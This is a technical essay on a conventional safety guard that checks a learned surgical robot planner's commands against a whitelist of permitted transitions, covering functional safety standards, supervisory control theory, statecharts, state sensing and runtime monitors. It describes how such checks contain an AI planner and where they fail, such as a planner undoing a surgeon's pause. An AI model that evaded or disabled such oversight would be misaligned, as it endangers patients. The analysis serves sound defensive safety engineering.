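ISO 10218 applies these levels to industrial robots. Its 2011 edition set performance level d with a Category 3 structure as the default for a robot's safety functions, one level below what the surgical example needs. The 2025 edition sets requirements function by function, but it excludes medical robots. A surgical counterpart could list functions such as "block a cut before the third clip" and give a level for each. One reason none exists may be that factory protections mostly end in the same action, stopping the arm, which is usually safe there but may not be when the arm has half closed a clip on an artery.

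### How the standards treat learned components

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has very little on AI. Its tables of software techniques neither recommend nor discourage AI at SIL 1 and mark it "not recommended" at every higher level, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. The entry covers only AI used for fault correction, but engineers have tended to read it as a verdict on AI in general. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), for example, treats current functional safety standards as not recommending AI at all. A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" with a written justification. In 2022, KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, complained in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on the subject.

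The first substantial answer was ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), still listed it as current in August 2026. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. They can identify the additional methods that Class II needs, but they know of no adequate methods for Class III. One system can contain several classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

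A separate scale, the usage level, describes where the AI sits in relation to the safety function:

| Usage level | Position of the AI | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A network that counts clips for the guard |
| A2 | Inside it, without such decisions | A network that only reports when the guard's camera is dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the system | A tool that drafts the guard's program |
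| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner whose errors determine how often the guard must act |
| D | Outside it, with no effect because of segregation | A planner that cannot influence the guard's ability to work |

The report identifies no set of methods that would make Class III technology safe enough at Levels A to C. At Level D, existing safety standards apply to every class. A Class III planner's acceptability therefore depends on whether its use falls under Level C or Level D.

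The planner appears to be Level C, because the report's example of that level is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system, and each out-of-order proposal is a demand. To argue for Level D, a manufacturer would have to show that the guard works however often the planner errs and whatever it proposes. The hourly hardware figure would still hold, because the planner's error rate cancelled out of it, but the allowance of 1 miss in 5,000 would not, because it depends on the planner being right in 199 out of 200 procedures. Level D would also appeal to manufacturers because it is the only level at which the AI may keep learning in use.

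The third edition of IEC 61508 will adopt some of this. In BSI's 2025 draft of part 1, the standard applies to Class I, and to Class II in combination with a new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A note adds that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. A chip maker could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 processor for surgical planners without evidence that a planner running on it chooses the right step. The corresponding clause in BSI's software draft, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, names all three classes without the same conditions, so the published wording will need careful reading.

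TS 22440 is meant to turn the technical report's guidance into requirements. Part 1 covers requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for it from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance on the same uses, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and part 3 gives examples. The series was still in preparation in spring 2026, when comments on the committee draft of part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April.

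### Certifying only the guard

A separate guard is useful because its maker can leave the planner largely uncertified. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes a gap between the methods that produce AI and those that safety standards recommend, and concludes that developers need alternative safety arguments. A conventional guard reduces the part of the system that needs such arguments. It is a short program with a list of permitted steps, and an assessor can read all of it. The planner can be opaque, and its makers can retrain it without rewriting the guard, although they would have to check that the new version does not make errors more often.

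TR 5469 supports this design. Its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and it describes a "safety cage" that confines the AI's output to a safe range. It also warns that overly simple limits can leave the AI doing little more than imitating the limiter. That is a real drawback for motion, but the permitted order for clipping and cutting is nearly fixed anyway, so the guard prevents very little that anyone would want the planner to do.

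The objection is that if a neural network counts the clips in the camera image, it is part of the safety function, just as the sensor is in ISA's scheme. Under TR 5469, the network then moves to Level A1 and is probably Class II at best. The manufacturer has kept AI out of the guard's decision but still uses it to produce the evidence for that decision. Checking the short, readable program therefore shows only that the guard responds correctly to a count that may be wrong.

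Even if the rest of the guard never failed, such a network would be allowed to report a missing clip as present in at most 1 of 5,000 bad proposals. TR 5469 suggests deriving the size of a test set from the target failure rate and the desired confidence. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent test scenes with no misses. The phase-estimating network on Yee and colleagues' rabbit robot fell far short of that standard.

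Those test scenes would also have to be the right ones. The guard faces a demand only when the planner has made a mistake, and the planner may well have made it because bile or smoke hid the place where a clip should be. A clip counter using the same picture would then face its hardest scenes exactly when the patient needed it, so its average accuracy over a whole operation would be too flattering. (Engineers treat such shared weaknesses as common-cause failures.)

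The argument for certifying only the guard still holds for facts that the guard can establish without learned perception. A switch in the clip applier can detect that the jaws closed on a clip, and a surgeon can confirm each clip by pressing a button. But neither the switch nor that confirmation can establish that the tube between the blades is the cystic duct. To establish that, the manufacturer has to qualify a learned component inside the safety function or keep a person responsible for identifying the duct.

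## Listing the states and the permitted transitions

The short program at the centre of the guard is mostly a table. Each row gives a command, the states in which the guard accepts it, and the state that should follow. The guard refuses everything else. Engineers call such a table a permitted-transition whitelist. To write one, a manufacturer defines the set of commands, chooses the facts that make up the state, and decides which commands each state allows.

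### A closed vocabulary of commands

The command list can start from SRT-H's 17 tasks. Eight of them return to the starting position, and the guard can treat these as one command. That leaves ten commands: a grasp, six clips, two cuts and "go back". The running example adds ten more: release the gallbladder, fit the clip applier, fit the scissors, remove the tool, load a clip, open the right jaws, move the left arm slightly, move the right arm slightly, pause, and call the surgeon. The two slight movements take a direction and a distance as parameters, and replace SRT-H's 18 corrective motions. The tool commands are requests to a nurse.

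Each command needs a written definition of where it starts and ends. From the ninth pig organ onwards, Hansen and colleagues moved the pull on the gallbladder from the "first clip" task to the "grasp" task. The task names stayed the same, so "grasp the gallbladder" covers two different movements in one dataset. A guard that treated the duct as stretched after every grasp would be wrong for one of them.

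SRT-H's instructions refer to the left and right tubes, while the guard's rules refer to the duct and the artery. Hansen and colleagues describe the left tube as "typically" the duct, so translating "left tube" as "duct" is another assumption, and it may be wrong for a particular patient. The surgeon should confirm which tube is which before the robot starts, and the guard should store the answer.

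SRT-H's task instructions come from a fixed list, so an exact lookup is enough to translate them. A planner built on a large language model might instead write "put another one just above the last". The safest solution is to stop the planner from writing free text. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) does this for a mobile robot by giving the language model a fixed set of actions and a fixed command format.

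Where free text is unavoidable, it has to be translated before the guard checks anything, and the translation may be wrong. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a method that samples several translations of a user's command into temporal logic and keeps the one that most samples agree on. Voting removes occasional errors, but not a misreading that all the samples share. Picking the listed command with the most similar wording would be worse, since "do not cut the duct yet" contains every word of "cut the duct". The guard should treat text that doesn't exactly match a listed command as no command.

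### Six variables and 384 combinations

The state needs enough facts to check every rule, but each extra fact is something else the robot must sense. Six variables are enough for a first version of the example: the number of clips on the duct (0 to 3), whether the robot has cut the duct, the same two facts for the artery, the tool on the right arm (clip applier, scissors or none), and whether the left arm holds the gallbladder.

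`4 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 384`

Most of these combinations should never occur. Under the three-clip rule ("cut only after three clips"), a tube has five acceptable conditions: uncut with zero, one, two or three clips, or cut with three. The total falls to:

`5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 150`

The duct-first rule ("finish the duct before the artery") reduces it further. The two tubes together now pass through nine stages, from no clips at all to both tubes clipped and cut:

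`9 × 3 × 2 = 54`

The rules reduce the number of possible orders even more sharply. If the three clips on each tube are interchangeable, six clips and two cuts can come in 8! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 1,120 distinct orders. There are 70 ways to interleave two four-step sequences, so only 70 of these orders satisfy the three-clip rule, and only one satisfies both rules.

The three-clip rule protects the patient. The duct-first rule mostly reflects how the research assistants happened to work, and a surgeon could have good reasons to start with the artery. Requiring the duct first makes the robot easier to predict and the table easier to check, but the manufacturer should note that this rule is there for convenience, because it can be an obstacle in an emergency.

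### The transition table

| Command | Precondition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the gallbladder | Not held | Held |
| Release the gallbladder | Held | Not held |
| Fit the clip applier | No tool | Clip applier |
| Fit the scissors | No tool | Scissors |
| Remove the tool | Clip applier or scissors | No tool |
| Place the first clip on the duct | Held; clip applier; duct uncut with 0 clips | Duct has 1 clip |
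| Place the second clip on the duct | Held; clip applier; duct uncut with 1 clip | Duct has 2 clips |
| Place the third clip on the duct | Held; clip applier; duct uncut with 2 clips | Duct has 3 clips |
| Cut the duct | Held; scissors; duct uncut with 3 clips | Duct cut |
| Place the first clip on the artery | Held; clip applier; duct cut; artery uncut with 0 clips | Artery has 1 clip |
| Place the second clip on the artery | Held; clip applier; duct cut; artery uncut with 1 clip | Artery has 2 clips |
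| Place the third clip on the artery | Held; clip applier; duct cut; artery uncut with 2 clips | Artery has 3 clips |
| Cut the artery | Held; scissors; duct cut; artery uncut with 3 clips | Artery cut |
| Go back; load a clip; open the right jaws; move either arm slightly | Limits on position, distance and number of attempts | None of the six variables |
| Pause; call the surgeon | None | Automatic operation stops |

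In one state, the duct has two clips, the left arm holds the gallbladder, and the right arm carries the clip applier. The guard then accepts three of the 13 commands that change the state: place the third clip on the duct, release the gallbladder, or remove the tool. If the planner proposes "cut the duct", the guard rejects the command because the right arm has the wrong tool and the duct has too few clips. If the nurse has already swapped the applier for the scissors, the guard still rejects it because of the clip count.

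Those 13 commands in 54 states make 702 pairs. The guard accepts 134 of them and refuses 568. The command places a clip or makes a cut in only eight of the accepted pairs, and grasps, releases or changes tools in the rest.

The guard checks preconditions only when a command starts. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) combines them with invariants, which must hold throughout a task, and abort conditions, which stop a task already under way. "Cut the duct" needs both additions because the gallbladder can slip out of the grasper while the blades are closing, which makes the precondition false after the guard has checked it.

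### Why the guard can ignore the rest of the sequence

The guard checks one command against one state at a time. With 54 states and 20 commands, there are only 1,080 pairs, which two people could review in a few days. Reviewing whole sequences would be impractical, because 20 commands allow 20¹⁷, or about 1.3 × 10²², sequences of length 17. A computer checking a million of them every second would need about 400 million years.

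The operation starts in an acceptable state, with no clips and no cuts, and every row in the table leads from one acceptable state to another. By induction, no sequence of permitted commands can end in an unacceptable state, provided that the guard reads the state correctly and the commands have the effects listed.

It also depends on the state containing everything about the past that is needed to apply the rules. To test this, an engineer looks for two histories that end in the same state but after which the guard should permit different commands. The six-variable table fails this test because it doesn't record whether the applier is loaded. After the first clip, the state is the same whether or not the arm has gone back to load another, but the guard should permit the second clip only if it has.

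Storing the missing piece of history in the state fixes this, and the guard still doesn't need a log. The value "clip applier" is split into "loaded applier" and "empty applier", and each clip command requires a loaded applier. The tool variable then has four values, so the 384 combinations become 512 and the 54 acceptable states become 72.

Some rules need a running count. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, give the example of a factory buffer, from which a machine can't take more parts than others have put in. Similarly, a surgical team can't remove more pieces of gauze than it inserted, and should not finish until the two numbers match. The guard needs to store only the difference between the totals, not the order of insertions and removals. This difference needs a maximum to keep the number of states finite. Each added variable also multiplies the number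 of states, which is called state explosion.

### Pause, recovery and surgeon takeover

The table so far describes an operation in which every command works. In practice, clips slip and graspers lose their hold, so the table also needs rows for recovering from such failures.

| What happens | State afterwards | What the list permits |
|---|---|---|
| The grasper loses the gallbladder | Not held | Grasp again, at most three times |
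| The applier closes without leaving a clip | Same clip count, empty applier | Go back, load a clip and try again |
| A clip slips off before the cut | One clip fewer | Put a new clip in the same place |
| A clip slips off after the cut | Cut with two clips, outside the 54 states | Surgeon takes over |
| The nurse fits the wrong tool | Wrong tool | Remove the tool |

Pause and surgeon takeover are separate modes. During a pause, the guard accepts nothing from the planner until a person resumes the operation. During a takeover, the surgeon controls the arms and the planner's commands have no effect. The planner can request either mode but must not be able to leave it, since otherwise it could undo a pause that a surgeon had ordered.

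When the surgeon hands control back, the guard must read the state again. The surgeon may have placed a clip, removed one or cut a tube, any of which would make a count stored before the takeover wrong. If the new reading matches none of the acceptable states, the surgeon keeps control.

The project page for *SRT-H* recommends letting people correct the robot by talking to it. Such a correction can bypass the planner, so the guard must come after the point where speech enters the system. Otherwise, a misheard word could start a movement that the guard never checked.

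### Statecharts

Drawn as a diagram, the flat table has 54 circles, and adding "pause" means drawing 54 more arrows. A statechart is a state diagram in which states can contain other states. The engineer can draw one box around the whole automatic operation and one arrow from that box to "paused", and the arrow applies to every state inside. A statechart can also have regions that run in parallel, each with its own current state.

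Researchers at the University of Verona and the Austrian company ACMIT used statecharts to control two robotic arms that assist a surgeon during prostate removal. In *Modelling of Surgical Procedures using Statecharts for Semi-Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, Falezza, Piccinelli and colleagues divide the chart into a procedure region, which contains the surgical steps, and a sensing region made up of observers. Each observer is a small state machine that monitors one thing, such as grip force or catheter position, and produces a trigger when it changes. Learned networks may run inside an observer, but only the procedure region determines how the robot responds to a trigger.

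The procedure region has three levels: the phase of the operation, the action within the phase, and the "surgeme", the smallest unit of movement. The system needs only four kinds of surgeme: stay still, move, rotate the tool, and open or close it. In one sequence, the left arm follows the catheter while the surgeon pulls it out. When an observer detects that the catheter has sped up and then stopped, the chart moves from "follow" to "grasp". The arm closes its grasper, pulls back slightly, and waits until the measured force passes a threshold, which confirms that it has hold of the catheter. The surgeon can say "stop" or "retry" during the sequence.

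The clip count belongs in the sensing region because an observer there keeps its count when the procedure resets. In the Verona design, an outer transition returns the inner state machines to their starting states. If the count existed only as a position in the procedure, that reset would send the robot back to "place the first clip" on a duct that already had two.

Nesting can also cause an error that can't occur in a flat table. The controller checks the outer levels first and stops at the first match, so an outer transition can permanently block an inner one that uses the same trigger. Falezza and colleagues call this "transitions shadowing". For example, if "jaws closed" ended the whole clipping action, the robot would never reach an inner latch check that waited for the same trigger. Falezza and colleagues recommend using triggers about the anatomy at the outer levels and triggers about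 the robot at the innermost one.

After about 20 minutes of training, three surgeons used the system to carry out 38 phases on a silicone model of the pelvis. The chart had no states for complications, which Falezza and colleagues leave to be handled manually.

### Supervisory control theory

So far, a person has written the list by hand. Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham began in the 1980s, offers a way to compute it. The engineer supplies one model of everything the robot and patient could do and another of everything the rules allow. An algorithm then works out which events to block in each state. The component that blocks them is called the supervisor, and in this example it is the guard.

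The theory divides events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. "Cut the duct" is controllable, but a clip slipping, an artery starting to bleed and a surgeon taking over are not. The supervisor therefore has to refuse any command after which an uncontrollable event could break a rule.

The analyst has to write the three-clip rule as a ban on an action: the robot must not cut the duct unless three clips are on it at that moment. The formula `G (cutDuct → threeClipsOnDuct)` has this form, because `cutDuct` is true only while the robot is cutting. If the rule instead banned the state in which the duct is cut and has fewer than three clips, the robot could never finish. A clip can slip off after the cut and no guard can prevent that, so the algorithm would block the cut, the last event that a guard can prevent. The analyst has to leave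 any clip lost after the cut to the surgeon.

Permitting a smaller set of behaviours is sometimes enough. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) gives the example of a robot that an uncontrollable event can push off its permitted routes. The solution is to permit only the routes from which this cannot happen.

*Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) points out that a guard that refused every command would often satisfy the safety rules. The theory therefore looks for the least restrictive supervisor, the one that permits as much as the rules allow. When the supervisor can observe every event, exactly one such supervisor exists, and a computer can find it in time that grows polynomially with the number of states. For the three-clip rule alone, it would permit all 70 orders. A list that permits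 just one of them is safe but stricter than that rule requires.

These guarantees weaken when the supervisor misses events, such as a clip that slips off behind a fold of tissue. Then there may be no single best supervisor, and finding a good one can take far too long.

A supervisor should also be nonblocking. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) defines this as being able to reach a "marked" state, which represents finished work, from every reachable state. In the example, the marked states are those with both tubes clipped and cut. "Surgeon in control" is also an acceptable way for the robot's part to end, but the surgeon can take over from any state, so marking it would make any list pass the check. The manufacturer should therefore run the check once with takeover excluded.

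In the original supervisory control theory, a supervisor can only permit or block events. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, extend the theory to supervisors that can force an event in time to pre-empt an uncontrollable one. This extension fits a guard with a stop function. Once the guard has accepted "cut the duct", it may be unable to block the closing of the blades as a separate command, but it can stop the arm before they close.

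Theunissen, Petreczky and colleagues (2014) applied the theory to medical equipment in *Application of supervisory control synthesis to a patient support table*. They computed a controller for the table that moves patients into an MRI scanner and tested it on the hardware. A report by the same team, *Application of supervisory control synthesis to MRI scannes*, found signs that the method made it easier to adapt the controller to new requirements. This would also help with a surgical guard, whose rules change with each hazard discovered after release. Engineers could edit the rule and recompute the transition table instead of finding every affected row by hand. An MRI table is a much easier case, though, because its builders know all the ways it can move.

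### How finely to divide the steps

A reasonable compromise between coarse and fine commands is to start a new command wherever the robot is about to do something it can't undo, and wherever a precondition may have changed. With a single command such as "clip and cut the duct", the guard would check the state once and miss every mistake made during the command. If every position setpoint were a command, no reviewer could read the list.

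*GARV* (2026) keeps commands coarse but still checks them in detail. It expands each high-level action into a series of smaller events, checks these events with a safety monitor, and returns either a certificate or an example of a violation. The certificate is only as reliable as the model used for the expansion, and *GARV* makes no claims about physical robots.

The state can also be too coarse. The clip count doesn't show which clip is missing. Suppose the robot has placed all three clips on the duct and the bottom one slips off. The count falls to two, so the table permits "place the third clip", and the robot puts another one at the top. The count is now three again, so the guard permits the cut, which leaves one clip on the patient's side where there should be two. Recording each of the three positions as filled or empty would prevent this, but it would increase the number of combinations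 from 384 to 1,536.

### Parameters, repetition and rate

A permitted command can still do harm if its parameters are wrong or the planner repeats it too often. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* checks each "move" command for obstacles within a certain angle and safety distance before the robot moves. The surgical guard needs similar limits on commands that move an arm slightly. It should limit the total distance within one step as well as each movement, because ten movements of 2 mm may each be acceptable but together shift the scissors by 20 mm.

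Repeated refusals also need a limit. In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, the system calls the language model again when a command fails its check. This makes sense after a random error, but if the planner has wrongly counted three clips on the duct, it may propose the same cut every three seconds, or 20 times in a minute. If the guard misreads one scene in 5,000 and its errors are independent, it has about a 1 in 250 chance of letting at least one of those 20 proposals through. After refusing the same command two or three times, the guard should pause the operation and call the surgeon.

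The guard must also distinguish a command to continue a step from a command to repeat it. SRT-H's planner issues "place second clip on left tube" several times while the arm carries out that one step. The guard can tell the two apart by tracking one more variable, the step in progress. While the step is running, the same command means "continue", and the guard accepts only that command, a small correction or a pause. Once the second clip is on, the tube no longer meets the precondition of having exactly one clip, so the guard rejects any further command to place it.

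Another reason to count grasps and releases is that the table treats each one as harmless, so a faulty planner could alternate between them indefinitely and bruise the gallbladder without breaking a rule.

### Signs of a bad list

A list copied from a successful run is likely to contain states from which the robot can't finish the procedure. SRT-H's script has one grasp, at the beginning. If the list permits a grasp only there, and the gallbladder slips out of the grasper after the second clip, the robot can never place the third. It could still keep changing tools, so a test that only looks for states with no permitted commands would miss the problem. A nonblocking check finds every state with this fault. The 54-state model would have 21 of them, because the gallbladder could be loose at any of seven intermediate stages, with any of three tools.

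Missing recovery steps are harder to find. If nobody has modelled a slipping clip, the list will pass its checks even without a row for replacing the clip. The table of unsafe commands from the hazard analysis helps find these gaps, because each entry in its "given but not carried out" row should have a matching recovery or takeover.

Wildcards save typing but can permit unintended transitions when the vocabulary grows. An engineer might replace the two cutting rows with "cut any tube that has three clips". The meaning is the same while the vocabulary contains only a duct and an artery. If a later version adds the main bile duct so that the robot can report where it is, the wildcard also permits cutting that duct. The table above has milder wildcards, such as "remove the tool", which covers 36 transitions. Software should print all 134 transitions so that a reviewer can read what each short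 row permits.

Different commands can also be given the same label by mistake. In describing the right arm, Falezza and colleagues use one trigger label for the spoken commands "stop" and "retry" and for "close the instrument", which makes the scissors cut the thread. Their table of symbols gives "stop" and "close" different labels, so this is almost certainly a misprint. In a table used to run the robot, the same mistake would make the scissors close when the surgeon said "stop". A program that rejects duplicate labels would catch it.

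### Does a fixed list defeat the purpose of a learned planner?

The main reason to use a learned planner is that tissue varies. The abstract of *SRT-H* argues that existing logic-based methods have difficulty with this variation. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* goes further, ranking recovery from unexpected events above perfect execution of a plan. It contrasts SRT-H with an earlier robot, STAR, which followed a hand-written state machine and relied on infrared markers and a special endoscope. On this view, a whitelist of transitions brings back the rigidity that learning was supposed to remove.

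The usual reply is that a list can fix the order of the steps and leave their execution free. The evidence from SRT-H supports this fairly well. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot coped with differences in anatomy and altered starting positions. The project page also shows it recovering from a missed grasp and from overshooting with the clip applier. In each case, the planner changed how the arm carried out a step but kept the order of the steps, so the whitelist would have permitted it. STAR's markers and endoscope helped it see the tissue, so they are not evidence against using a state machine to fix the order of steps.

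If only one order is allowed, a simple script could choose the next step without ever picking the wrong one, whereas the learned planner is only 97% accurate. The script can't recognise when a clip is properly in place or when the arm needs a correction, so learning is useful for these judgements. For this short part of the operation, a manufacturer could reasonably use the script to choose the steps and the planner only for those judgements.

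If the artery starts to bleed while the duct has one clip, the right response may be to clip the artery at once. The three-clip rule allows this but the duct-first rule forbids it, so a strict list would delay the step the patient needs. The manufacturer can suspend the duct-first rule once a surgeon confirms the bleeding, which makes the other 96 of the 150 states available again. Even then, the planner may not respond correctly, because the red dye in its tests changed the colour of the picture but didn't flow from a vessel or hide the next place to clip. For now, calling the surgeon gives up little demonstrated adaptability.

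The list can cover unusual anatomy if someone enters the details. For example, if the surgeon sees before the robot starts that the artery has two branches, and enters three tubes instead of two, the guard can build a new table with the same rule for each tube. Under the three-clip rule, this table has 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 750 acceptable states, or 78 if the surgeon also fixes the order of the tubes. The planner is again the weaker part, because its training included no such organs.

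A short duct may have room for only two clips, and a surgeon might accept two or close the duct in some other way. A planner trained on enough human operations could learn to do the same, but the whitelist would still stop it at the second clip. The surgeon would then have to finish by hand, even if the planner would have completed the operation safely.

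## How the guard knows what state the operation is in

The transition table protects the patient only if the guard reads the state correctly. If the guard has recorded the main bile duct as the cystic duct, the robot can put three clips on the wrong duct and cut it without breaking a rule.

### Measured, inferred and confirmed facts

The robot's sensors measure some of the facts in the state directly. The guard has to infer others from camera images, usually with a neural network, and the surgeon can confirm the few that matter most.

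| Fact | Where it comes from | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool on the right arm | Measured by a tag in the tool | The tag belongs to another tool |
| Position of the instrument tip | Calculated from joint sensors | The drive cables stretch, so the tip is slightly off |
| The applier has closed on a clip | Measured by a switch in the jaws | The clip slips off afterwards |
| The gallbladder is held | Measured from grip force and jaw opening | The grasper holds other tissue |
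| A clip closes the whole duct | Inferred from images | The far side of the clip is out of sight |
| A tube is cut | Inferred from images | A strand remains behind it |
| Which tube is the cystic duct | Inferred from images or confirmed by the surgeon | The network or the surgeon misreads the anatomy |

The measured facts are mostly about the robot, while the inferred ones are about the patient. The clip count is partly measured and partly inferred, since a switch can count the clips the applier has closed and the camera can show whether they are still there. If the two counts differ, the guard can use the lower one, which at worst makes it refuse a cut it could have allowed.

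A tube's identity has no lower value for the guard to fall back on, so the guard needs the value "unknown". Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend this value wherever a neural network supplies facts to conventional software. In their scheme, the network also passes on its evidence, its uncertainty and how long the answer remains valid. In the running example, the tubes move when the grasper loses the gallbladder and takes hold of it again. The earlier answers are then no longer valid, so the guard should reset both identities to "unknown".

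### Why surgeons cut the wrong duct

Surgeons find identification hard too. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* puts the rate of main bile duct injury in keyhole gallbladder removal at 0.3 to 0.7%, three times the rate in open surgery. It quotes an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries by Way and colleagues, who found that the primary cause of error in 97% of cases was "a visual perceptual illusion", meaning that the surgeon usually made the intended cut but on the wrong tube.

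According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury Associated with Anomalies of the Right Hepatic Sectoral Ducts*, the ducts surgeons most often mistake for the cystic duct are the main bile duct and a misplaced duct from the right side of the liver. In the cases Way and colleagues studied, surgeons did not correct themselves even after noticing irregularities. *Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of legal claims, also found that misperception often kept surgeons from recognising the problem during the operation. A neural network has a similar weakness, because if it misreads an image once, it will probably misread it again three seconds later.

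The 97% describes operations that ended in injury. It gives no indication of how often surgeons misread the anatomy and notice in time.

### The critical view of safety

Guidelines ask surgeons to establish the "critical view of safety" before they place the first clip. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, list its three criteria:

- The surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the liver and the duct that leaves the liver.
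- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the cystic plate, the tissue that attaches it to the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The main bile duct does not enter the gallbladder, so if exactly two tubes do, they should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Mistaking one for the other is less dangerous, because the robot clips and cuts both. The third criterion can also reveal an artery that branches early, because three tubes then enter the gallbladder. A manufacturer could therefore require the critical view before the robot places the first clip.

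*The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that surgeons can establish the critical view in 90 to 95% of operations but often do so in only 10 to 15%. It also states, citing Way and colleagues, that properly establishing the view prevents over 97% of major bile duct injuries. This appears to misread the 97% above, which is the share of injuries caused by misperception. Some of the surgeons who caused those injuries might also have misjudged the critical view. Xiang and colleagues cite video reviews in which surgeons often believed they had established the view when they had not.

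SAGES, a society of American gastrointestinal surgeons, organised a competition for software that recognises the view. The organisers collected 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, and three surgeons from a pool of 20 rated each one. The best of the 13 teams scored 69 out of 100 on mean average precision, which measures how well a system ranks frames that meet a criterion above frames that do not. That team's software judged all three criteria correctly in about 78% of frames.

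Even 78% overstates performance, because most frames do not meet the criteria and a system can score well by usually answering "no". On the two-structures criterion, the same team had 92% accuracy but only 59% on macro-F1, which gives more weight to missed positives. Performance also varied across the ten groups of videos, which had different conditions. The competition scored each team on its second-worst group, and the best of these scores was 59, from a team that averaged 69 overall.

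Alapatt and colleagues conclude that the leading systems are approaching expert level. Their lower benchmark is an imaginary expert who sides with the minority whenever the three raters disagree and gets 57% of frames right. No real surgeon would do that consistently, so beating this benchmark is weak evidence that a system is near expert level.

Part of the difficulty is that the anatomy is small and indistinct. *CasCVS-Net* (2026) reports that the cystic plate and the hepatocystic triangle remain hard to locate and outline. Other software marks where it is safe to work. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes GoNoGoNet, which learned from experts' markings of safe and unsafe areas and colours the surgeon's picture to show them. A guard could use such a map to refuse a clip in an unsafe area, regardless of how the planner labelled the tube.

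### Phase recognition

Software is much better at recognising the phase of an operation. The usual test is Cholec80, a public set of recorded gallbladder removals. *SurgicalMamba* (Oh and Sun, 2026) reports 94.6% accuracy on it using only past and current frames, as a guard would have to. *LapaFM* (2026) reports 93.1%, and *Shifted Window Temporal Transformer for YOLO-Guided Phase Recognition in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Surgery* (2026) reports 92%.

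These results are of little use for counting clips, because all the clipping and cutting in the running example falls within one phase, so even a perfect phase recogniser could not distinguish the second clip from the third. The phase is also short. It makes up 2,951 of the 47,625 frames in the *Shifted Window* test, or about 6%, so a system that missed the whole phase and got everything else right would still label 94% of frames correctly. The tested system found 93% of the phase's frames, but about one in six of the frames it labelled "clipping and cutting" belonged to another phase.

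Oh and Sun describe a related problem with memory. The same views return throughout an operation, and the type of network Oh and Sun started from stores each view on top of earlier ones like it, so it can distinguish them only by age. Their version stores a view differently depending on what has happened since the last one. This helps when another phase comes in between, but it may not help with the second and third clips, which look much alike and follow each other within one phase.

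Accuracy is lower on other operations. On hysterectomy recordings, SurgicalMamba reached 89.5% and LapaFM 82.7%. *Surg-R1* (2026) reports that a model that can explain its answers reached 80.9% on Cholec80 but only 49.9% on gastric bypass, where the same action, such as closing a stapler, occurs in several phases.

### Monitors for robotic surgery

In 2020, Yasar and Alemzadeh described a "context-aware" monitor. It classified the surgeon's current gesture from the robot's motion data, then applied an error detector trained for that gesture. This approach is sound because a movement that is normal in one gesture may be an error in another. But if the monitor misclassifies the gesture, it applies the wrong detector.

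The research version of the da Vinci robot gives access to its sensor data, but it runs on hardware that hospitals no longer use for surgery, so Gogoladze and colleagues had to work from the camera picture. They ran their monitor for 15 minutes of a stomach cancer operation in Utrecht. A neural network searched each frame for four kinds of instrument and counted one as visible if it covered more than 50 pixels. A program called NuRV then checked the property `G (inCameraView)`, which requires all four to be in view at all times. The surgeon received no warnings.

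The monitor was fast enough. The slowest frame took 36 milliseconds of the 40 available, and the logic check never took more than 6.1.

The property failed often, apparently because instruments were out of view. In a sample of 30 frames that the team labelled by hand, the forceps were visible in only 11, so the property as written failed in at least 19, however well the network performed. On average, about two of the four instruments were in view, and the surgeon was probably not using the others. A more useful property would cover only instruments inside the patient, but checking it would require data from the robot.

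The network also got 14 of the 120 readings in the sample wrong. In 11 of these, it reported an instrument that was not there, which hides a violation. That is 19% of the 59 readings in which the instrument was absent. The sample is small, and the team had trained the network on a different operation, removal of the oesophagus. They consider this accuracy sufficient for the property they tested, but it would not be sufficient for a guard deciding whether to allow a cut.

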